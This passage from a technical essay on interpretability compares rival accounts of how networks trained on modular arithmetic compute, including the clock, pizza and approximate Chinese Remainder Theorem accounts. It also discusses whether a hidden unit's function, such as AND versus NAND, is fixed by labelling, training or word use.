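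One could also forbid the map from producing activations that no input produces, since the proof depends on mapping mixed codes to such activations. But this would exclude reasonable tests. When we checked whether Q holds "A and B" in the toy network, one intervention set both P and Q to 1, a combination that no input produces.

Testing the map on new inputs is more promising. In the main experiment on the names task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on entirely different names, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the random version. With the trained version, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model had learned something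 that applied to names in general.

Testing a map on new inputs does not always rule out success on a random network. In the list-comparison task, the maps that scored above 80% on random networks did so on examples not used in training. Those examples came from the same source as the training examples, whereas the new names differed in a way that mattered to the task. A good test therefore requires some idea of what the map might be relying on. The names experiment also tested only one algorithm. It distinguishes the trained model from the random one, but a different algorithm for the same task might also have passed on the trained model.

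## A test case: which algorithm do networks trained on modular arithmetic use?

Modular addition has become a standard task for comparing rival accounts of what a network does. Numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. A small network can learn the task perfectly, and an experimenter can check every possible input, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how such networks compute the answer.

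### Addition or multiplication?

The networks receive tokens, not numbers, and the experimenter decides which number each token stands for. Here are two ways of numbering the same six tokens:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For addition modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| For multiplication modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

C and F give B under both numberings, because 2 + 5 = 1 modulo 6 in the first and 2 × 5 = 3 modulo 7 in the second. The numberings agree in this way for all 36 pairs because the second row lists the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰ = 1, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. (The number 3 is a generator, meaning that its powers include every nonzero number modulo 7.) This example works like the box that adds or multiplies, but with whole numbers instead of voltages.

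Many experiments use 113 tokens. Addition modulo 113 has the same table as multiplication among the 113 nonzero squares modulo 227, once each number n is renamed as 4ⁿ modulo 227. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 16 × 64 = 116. A network that starts from random weights and has no other training on these tokens gets the same data under either description, so no measurement of its weights could show that it adds rather than multiplies.

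These two descriptions use different sets of numbers, but Definition 3 requires them to use the same symbols. Renaming every number x as x + 1 is simpler and meets that requirement, and the same network then computes a + b − 1. Some other renamings, such as multiplying every number by 5, leave addition unchanged, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b).

The table does exclude most operations. For example, multiplication modulo 113 is not a renaming of addition if it includes zero, because zero times anything is zero, whereas adding any fixed number to two different numbers gives two different results. A network trained only on this table gives us no grounds for preferring one description, but a language model might, since its training data contains the token "12" in many other contexts.

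### The trigonometric account

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It first memorised those pairs and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the finished network works with angles:

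1. The embedding places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two angles, using the rule that cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the final weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up these cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the c with the largest total is its answer.

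The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. One frequency would be enough in principle to identify it, but its margin over some wrong answers would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer has a cosine of −0.99, so adding the cosines across frequencies separates it clearly from the right answer.

Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The five frequencies occupy ten directions in the output of the MLP block, one for each sine and cosine. Keeping only those directions halved the network's error, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing. These results are convincing evidence that the network depends on w(a + b) at a few frequencies and on little else, but they are weaker evidence about how it gets from two separate angles to their sum, the step where the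 later disagreements begin.

The finding seems to extend beyond transformers that read tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric rules in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

### Frequencies that depend on the names

A network's frequencies depend on how we number the tokens. If we multiply every token's number by 14, the operation is still addition, but frequency 14 becomes frequency 1 and frequency 42 becomes frequency 3. A renumbering that does not preserve addition can hide the frequencies completely.

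This seems to have misled people who studied multiplication. They reported that networks trained to multiply use waves of every frequency, while those trained to add use only a few. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113 and found the same flat spectrum with the numbers in their usual order. When Nguyen reordered them as powers of 3, four frequencies stood out. The number of units in the MLP block with more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency rose from none to 496 out of 512. The pattern held for ten prime moduli and, for modulus 113, in about 80% of runs from different random starting points.

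The mathematics gave good reason to expect this. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses the same renaming to predict how a network will arrange its embeddings for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already constructed weights for multiplication by hand and reported that trained networks learned similar features. According to Nguyen, those hand-made weights contain the discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to get a given number.

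Nguyen concludes that the transformer reduces multiplication to addition of discrete logarithms. That is a fair description, but no part of the network has to calculate a logarithm. The embedding is a table with one row for each token, and training can put any angle in any row. If a network that adds has a certain angle in the row for 2, a network that multiplies could have the same angle in the row for 9, because 9 is 3². Nguyen's experiment was in effect addition modulo 112 with shuffled tokens. It shows that the two tasks don't need different algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether to describe the network as adding or multiplying.

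### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the trigonometric account the clock algorithm and described networks that did not fit it. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they replaced the attention pattern with a constant, so attention could no longer multiply one input by the other. These networks still learned the task perfectly.

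The proposed explanation is the pizza algorithm. It starts with the same circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The table shows this for a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. All the pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 | 60° |
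| 0, 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 11, 3 | 330°, 90° | 30° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10, 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 | none |
| 9, 5 | 270°, 150° | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 8, 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 60° |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Doubling a midpoint's angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. The method fails only for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre.

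ReLU units can approximately double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network therefore does not need to multiply its inputs.

The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is small when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about the right answer for such inputs.

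Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network with constant attention by keeping only one circle of its embedding at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy was only 32.8%, because it made errors on nearly opposite pairs. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

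They also devised a measure that is close to 0 when the score of the right answer depends mainly on a − b. It was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they varied the strength of attention between the two settings, networks switched quite abruptly from one pattern to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. In some networks near the boundary, some circles may work as clocks and others as pizzas.

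Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was 6–12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study, so their comparison of clock and pizza covered a minority of the networks they trained.

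### Do clocks occur in practice?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They looked at what the units of the first MLP layer receive, before the ReLU. Earlier work had found that this is usually a sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are phases, fixed shifts that differ from unit to unit. If the two phases in each unit are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

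(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so all the units with this frequency receive only the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the units together receive both angles separately, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock algorithm would need the units to receive only the angle of a + b, which neither case allows.

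To find out which case occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both downloaded networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the input to a group of units with the same frequency, and the points filled a disc. The units of the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when a was close to b, a pattern that had been used to identify pizza networks. The torus appeared only in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side.

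This is strong evidence against the clock as a description of what reaches the MLP units. The two kinds of transformer still differ, however. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in the output scores, which a shared disc at an earlier stage doesn't by itself explain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found slight differences in the distribution of phases that were too consistent to be chance.

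Part of the conflict with the original account may come from measuring at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted the MLP units' outputs, after the ReLU, and found products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted sums to the units' inputs, before the ReLU. Both findings can be right, since applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces products of them. The ReLU would then do most of the multiplying that attention does in the clock account, although Nanda and colleagues also found products in two attention heads.

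### One template for all the variants

Several of the same researchers took a more conciliatory position in an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). They claim that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

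The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem lets someone find a number modulo 15 from its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 15 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3 and 4 on division by 5. The first remainder restricts the answer to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second restricts it to 4, 9 or 14, so it must be 14. Each of these two sets is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor.

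A prime such as 113 has no divisors to use in this way, but each frequency groups numbers similarly. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle at frequency 14, and numbers that differ by 11 are neighbours at frequency 41. One unit might respond to 42, 50 and 58, and another to 39, 50 and 61. Only 50 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Real units respond to larger sets, so a network needs several frequencies to single out one answer.

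They calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. In many networks with one to four layers, they could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, frequencies that give exact cosets appeared in the networks more often than other frequencies.

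The experiments also resolved a disagreement about how many frequencies networks learn. Theorists had derived solutions that use all of them, while people who examined transformers had found a handful. McCracken and colleagues found both results in networks without attention. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every frequency. Adding either an embedding or another layer reduced the number sharply, though the researchers do not know why.

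They compare their template to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of connected points that remains the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a queue or a linked list. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. But the more general template supports fewer predictions. For example, it does not determine whether a network's confidence depends on a − b, which Zhong and colleagues measured. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a damaged network will get wrong needs the more detailed description.

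### Representations and cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with an operation that satisfies a few rules, such as every element having an inverse. Another is the set of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the operation is doing one rearrangement and then another. Researchers hoped that one account would cover both.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and proposes a more general algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, which gives the clock algorithm. For any group, a network could multiply the matrices for a and b, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of a possible answer c, and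 measure how close the product is to the identity matrix.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the same experiments for rearrangements of five and six objects but reached different conclusions. According to McCracken and colleagues, it found circuits based on cosets. Cosets can help by ruling out answers. Suppose one rearrangement of five objects moves object 1 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2. The combined rearrangement must move object 1 to place 2. Only 24 of the 120 possible answers do so, and these 24 form a coset. Similar facts about the other objects narrow the answer down to one.

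McCracken and colleagues treat this result as refuting the claim that networks use representations for every group. They also conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for all groups, so they are not neutral. Stander and colleagues studied the same task with the same set-up, so the two accounts would be hard to reconcile by saying that they describe different kinds of network.

But the two accounts may be compatible. One representation of a rearrangement is a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, in which the entry in row 2, column 1 is 1 if object 1 moves to place 2. Each entry therefore records whether the rearrangement belongs to a certain coset, so finding units that respond to cosets does not rule out this representation. To decide between the accounts, researchers need to test for an intermediate result that only one of them predicts. For example, they could check whether the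 network computes the entire product of two matrices or only a few of its entries. Wu and colleagues took up the problem in a 2024 paper whose title refers to a "unified and verified understanding" of such networks.

### Which disagreements can evidence end?

| Disagreement | Status |
|---|---|
| Does multiplication need many more frequencies than addition? | Refuted by evidence: the extra frequencies come from the order of the numbers |
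| Do the MLP units of ordinary transformers receive only the angle of a + b? | Probably refuted: they receive the midpoint |
| Do networks learn all the frequencies or a few? | Each is true of different networks |
| Do the units receive a disc or a torus? | Each is true of different networks |
| Do networks use trigonometry or approximate cosets? | The same mechanism at two levels |
| Do networks use representations or cosets? | Unsettled, and perhaps partly a difference of level |
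| Does the network add or multiply? | Two labellings of the same table, which no test on the network can separate |

Classifying a disagreement as "the same mechanism at two levels" requires a rule for when two descriptions count as the same algorithm. Comparing the two XOR formulas in the first section, where one has the other's intermediate results inverted, required such a rule too.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Under this rule, the two XOR formulas are equivalent if researchers allow either labelling of a hidden unit, because any network that fits one will fit the other after a change of labels. Clock and pizza are not equivalent, because their formulas for the scores fit different networks.

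### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva turn the rule into a test that does not require anyone to know what either network's algorithm is:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's, and back.
3. Count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If this happens half the time, the activations do not distinguish the two networks, and the score is 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

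They first tried the test on networks whose methods they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six methods into transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks that shared a method scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the scores also reflected how similar the methods were.

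Sun and Toneva then used the names task ("Robert gave a ring to"), for which other researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they could only guess at the reason.

The result depends on which changes count as harmless in the first step, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this choice sets the level of the comparison. Nguyen's modular arithmetic networks settled on different frequencies from one random start to another. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so a linear map cannot turn one into the other. The test would probably separate two such networks, although Nguyen, like most people, would say they run the same algorithm. For the test to give that result, a researcher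 would have to count networks with other frequencies as variants.

The disc and the torus raise a similar problem. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc by adding its coordinates in pairs, but no linear map can recover the torus from the disc. A test that requires a linear map in each direction may therefore put them in different classes, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put them in one.

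A researcher who compares a network trained on addition modulo 112 with one trained on multiplication modulo 113 must also decide which inputs correspond. The networks will look unrelated if 2 is matched with 2, 3 with 3 and so on, but they can turn out to be equivalent if each number n is matched with 3ⁿ modulo 113, so that 2 corresponds to 9. A high similarity score would then be good evidence that the two networks share an algorithm, but it would not give a reason to call that algorithm addition rather than multiplication.

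## Where the comparison with gates and neurons fails for trained networks

The idea that a layer of a trained network computes several functions rests on an argument by analogy:

1. A gate's physical behaviour leaves open which function it computes.
2. The mechanisms around the gate can select one of these functions.
3. Other mechanisms could select a different one, even at the same time.
4. The layers of trained networks are like gates in these respects.
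5. So a layer of a trained network computes several functions.

Fresco and colleagues argue for the first three claims, but not for the fourth. They say only that researchers should allow for indeterminacy when they explain artificial systems, and that engineers might find it useful.

In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) ask what it takes for a network to encode a set of logical statements. The answer depends on an encoding map, which pairs the network's states with ways of making the statements true or false. They cite the three-state device that computes OR or AND as an example of what can go wrong. If any map is allowed, a network that always settles into the same state encodes every consistent set of statements, because the map can pair that state with a way of making them all true.

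This is closer to Putnam's rock than to a gate, which has only a few readings, and these hold under every test. Whether layers are like gates depends on more specific comparisons.

### Inputs and outputs of different kinds

The inputs and the output of gate G are all voltages, so one labelling covers all three. But a layer usually turns one set of quantities into another, such as two digits into the activations P and Q. Definition 3 does not specify which value of Q counts as the same quantity as a digit of 1.

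An activation of 1 has no fixed significance from one unit to the next. If a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, its activations become ten times as large, but the network behaves exactly as before.

Sutter and colleagues fix the labels only at the network's input and output. Their maps must leave the input unchanged and take the highest-scoring answer as the output, but each layer in between can have its own reversible recoding. This suits their question about algorithms, but it would be too loose as a rule for "the same labels", because separate codes make every gate multiply specifiable.

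Each block adds its result to the residual stream vector it reads, so one could adopt a stricter rule that every direction in the stream must keep the same label throughout. Suppose that the component along some direction is either high or low at each token position, and that an attention block and an MLP block together make it high at the last position only if it was high at two earlier positions. The inputs and the output lie along the same direction, so the rule gives them the same labelling. The two blocks still compute AND if high means true and OR if low means true, as gate G does.

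This rule is an inference from how transformers work, and neither Fresco and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues propose it. It also covers only some cases. For example, a block might read "the subject is singular" from one direction and "the sentence is in the present tense" from another, then write "the verb needs an -s" to a third. Nothing about the residual stream determines whether a high value along the third direction corresponds to high or low values along the other two.

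d'Avila Garcez and Odense avoid the difficulty by interpreting only a network's visible units. In their framework, the values of hidden units make no difference to what the network encodes. That is reasonable for their purposes, but hidden units are the ones that interpretability researchers want to describe.

This difference changes the conclusion more than it weakens it. The claim "this layer computes several functions" is incomplete until we specify which codes have to change together. If every code can change separately, the claim is true of every unit and therefore uninformative. If each direction keeps its label, the claim is more informative but holds for fewer parts of the network.

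### The two sides of a ReLU

Gate G's two voltage ranges have matching roles, and so do the two states of a threshold unit. Unit A computes AND by firing when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. If an engineer reverses the signs of its weights and cut-off, the new unit computes NAND, firing exactly when A does not. A reader can get the same information from either unit.

Reversing the signs in a ReLU unit has a different effect, as unit Q shows:

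| Digits | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Q | Q with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the unit turns AND into NOR. A reader that receives only the reversed unit's output cannot recover AND, because that output is zero for both (0, 1) and (1, 1). In general, a ReLU preserves the size of a positive sum but outputs zero for every negative sum.

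Despite this asymmetry, the labels in a description of Q can still be exchanged. If 0 counts as true for both the digits and the activation, Q computes OR. But the two descriptions may no longer be equally good. Suppose a unit's activation grows with the strength of the evidence that a text is in French, and later units use the size of that activation. If activity means "true", the description can include how strong the evidence is. If silence means "true", the statement can be true in only one way but false to many degrees. This is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to prefer the labelling in which activity means "true".

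An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows why it isn't conclusive. They describe a hand-built network that receives two pairs of numbers and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For the first pair, it uses two units:

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

H₁ and H₂ are both zero if the numbers match, and otherwise one of them is active. In the algorithm that Geiger and colleagues match to this network, the variable for the pair is 1 when the numbers are the same, so two zeros count as true. The network's final output also counts as "yes" when it is zero. One could also say that H₁ and H₂ detect a difference, and that "same" is just the absence of one. The two descriptions agree about everything the network does, so the shape of the ReLU does not force a choice between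 them.

The asymmetry also depends on the activation function. Tanh, another common choice, doesn't have it, because reversing the sign of the sum only reverses the sign of the output. The residual stream is also symmetrical, apart from the rescaling operation, because reversing a direction in all the weights that write to it or read from it doesn't change the model's behavior.

Fresco and colleagues do not discuss activation functions, so it is unclear how far they would accept this objection. The objection seems to weaken the claim that neither labelling is privileged, but only for units that have an asymmetrical activation function and whose readers use the size of the activation. If the readers only check whether a unit is active, the comparison with gates still holds.

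### Readers that train with the layer

To support the Massive Multiple Specifiability hypothesis, Fresco and colleagues quote the view that evolution tends to redeploy existing neural structures for new abilities. On this view, a later mechanism uses a function that the structure was already computing.

Ordinary training adjusts a layer and its internal readers together, so it does not follow this order. Suppose a network contains unit A, which computes AND, and a new part needs OR of the same digits. If A's weights are frozen, the new part can't get OR from A, as the password example showed. If everything trains together, the new part's errors also change the weights leading into A's layer. The layer might then contain P and Q, which provide both functions in separate directions.

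Training can therefore give two readers what they need without making them read the same unit in two codes, so the argument is a weaker guide to what to expect inside trained networks. When two readers obtain different functions from a layer, separate readout is at least as likely an explanation as multiple specifiability, and researchers would have to rule it out. Brains differ from trained networks only in degree here, because brain areas also develop and learn together.

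A reader added to a frozen network fits the brain hypothesis better. A probe has to work with whatever the layer already provides, as do the coloured frame and the new output meanings in adversarial reprogramming. But the extra function depends on something outside the original network, and the network itself may never use the layer that way.

The history of training might decide between labellings. Geiger and colleagues argue that it matters for explanation because people usually want to predict how a network will handle new inputs and how further training will change it, as well as understand how it now handles the inputs they have tested. They imagine a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces are alike in the sense above. If the child has a general way of judging sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A description that identifies this general step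 is more useful than one that fits only the original pictures.

They conclude that the best descriptions use variables that are part of how the system works. d'Avila Garcez and Odense similarly suggest that an encoding map should be relevant to the network's ability to learn from its data. They add that nobody has yet produced general conditions for when a map is relevant in this way.

Both proposals give reasons to reject the arbitrary maps under which every network encodes everything, but they don't seem to settle whether a hidden unit computes AND or NAND, because relabelling the unit doesn't change any prediction, even about new inputs or the effects of further training.

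### Readers that researchers can see

Geiger and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record and change any activity in a brain as precisely as they like. They point out that researchers studying artificial networks are already nearly in this position, limited mainly by the computation their methods require.

A trained network's weights already contain a full list of its connections, whereas it took decades to find the mechanisms around one cell in the locust. Fresco and colleagues say that researchers may regard the explanation of a neuron's behaviour as complete once they have identified all the relevant structures before and after it. In a trained network, they may still need a lot of work to find out what each reader does, but no reader inside the network can go unnoticed in a part that nobody has dissected yet. The list leaves out only readers outside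 the network, such as a company's filter.

What counts as an input is also clearer for a trained network than for a neuron. Fresco and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked whether a change in temperature or a sudden jolt is a signal to a machine or interference. Dennett thought that for an artefact this depends on the designer's choice, but a brain has no designer. The developers of a neural network did make this choice, since its software specifies every input and activation, so its grounding function is nearly a matter of record, while a neuron's is a hypothesis.

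Complete access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even for networks small enough to search exhaustively. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two possible causes, each with its own remedy. In underspecification, many explanations fit the same data, and researchers can reduce the number by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow. In overdetermination, the network has redundant pathways, which more targeted interventions can reveal. Neither remedy rules out relabelling a hidden unit.

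Geiger and colleagues describe another kind of case that survives complete access. Here are two circuits for deciding whether two pairs are alike:

- The stepwise circuit checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, and compares the results.
- The direct circuit also checks whether the first pair match, but works out its final answer from all four inputs at once.

No part of the direct circuit holds the result "the second pair match", but the other two values determine it. For example, if the first pair match and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match. With a suitable translation, the direct circuit therefore counts as running the stepwise algorithm. But the interventions look odd, because setting "the second pair match" to false in the direct circuit means replacing the part that produces the answer with one that outputs the opposite of the first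 comparison.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the direct circuit runs the stepwise algorithm in a minimal sense. Many people would say that it doesn't really do so, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to a feeling that the description explains little. More measurement would not settle the disagreement, because every connection in both circuits is already known. The dispute is about which translations to allow, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this choice is unavoidable.

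The visibility of readers does not weaken the conclusion that layers are multiply specifiable and, if anything, makes it easier to assess. With the locust, someone can always suspect that an apparent indeterminacy is a gap in the data. That suspicion is no longer reasonable for a small network when two descriptions still fit after researchers have checked every connection and intervention.

### Tokens with many uses

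If a network has learned only a table of sums, someone can rename the tokens and describe it as multiplying. But a language model has encountered "12" in prices, dates, recipes and descriptions of juries, so a new meaning for "12" would have to fit all of those uses.

Arithmetic makes this point precise. Suppose a network has learned only addition modulo 113. There are 112 ways to assign the numbers to its tokens that make its addition table correct, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero number preserves all the sums. Any token except the one for zero could therefore stand for 1. If the same tokens also appear in a multiplication table, only one of the 112 assignments makes both tables correct, because only 1 leaves every number it multiplies unchanged.

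The second use therefore rules out many alternative descriptions, but not all of them. If we rename every number x as x + 1, the table of sums still gives a + b − 1, and the table of products gives ab − a − b + 2. These descriptions fit perfectly, although nobody would have a reason to use them. Adding more contexts makes it harder to find a second description in familiar terms, but can't make one impossible.

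Bishop and Nasuto (2026) claim in a footnote to *From Maps to Metabolism* that as a logical system becomes more complex, fewer functions can be consistently assigned to it, but its function always remains relative to a choice of mapping. This is compatible with the theorem of Fresco and colleagues that multiple specifiability becomes more common as the number of inputs grows. The theorem is about how many functions change when 0 and 1 are exchanged, and each of those functions still has only one dual, whereas the footnote is about how many functions a single system can be said to compute. Bishop and Nasuto offer no proof, but the two arithmetic tables are a small example of what they describe.

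Their larger argument is that running the right computation is not enough for consciousness, because what a system computes always depends on an observer. In their example, someone connects a chess program to a strip of coloured lights, with one lamp for each square and a colour for each piece. The program runs as before, but it now controls part of an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it.

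This claim is too strong if it means that both descriptions explain the program equally well. One could restate the rules of chess as rules about lamps, but only chess explains why anyone wrote a program that follows those rules. A similar reply applies to language models. Exchanging true and false throughout English would also require exchanging "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treating every assertion as a denial. The ordinary meanings explain why people wrote the texts the model learned from, while the exchanged meanings explain this only when translated back into the ordinary ones.

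A part's function depends on its neighbours, whose own functions are just as uncertain, and this creates a regress. Shagrir notes that the indeterminacy can extend to an entire system, which is why some philosophers appeal to facts about the environment. For a language model, the relevant environment is the way people use words. If only the weights count, the regress does not stop. If facts about word use also count, it stops at the model's inputs and outputs, and a claim that the whole model adds 26 and 49 is as determinate as the meanings of "26" and "49".

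Geiger and colleagues also assume, without defending this, that the inputs and outputs already have content. They leave aside how they acquired it, and let each inner part get its content from its causal role. This works well for many claims about hidden units. For example, a researcher might claim that a unit is active exactly when the subject is singular and the sentence is in the present tense. The tokens have established meanings, so this claim is either true or false, and researchers can test it.

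The meanings of the tokens do not determine what the unit's own output stands for, though. A researcher could swap the labels on that output and call the function NAND instead of AND, without relabeling any tokens.
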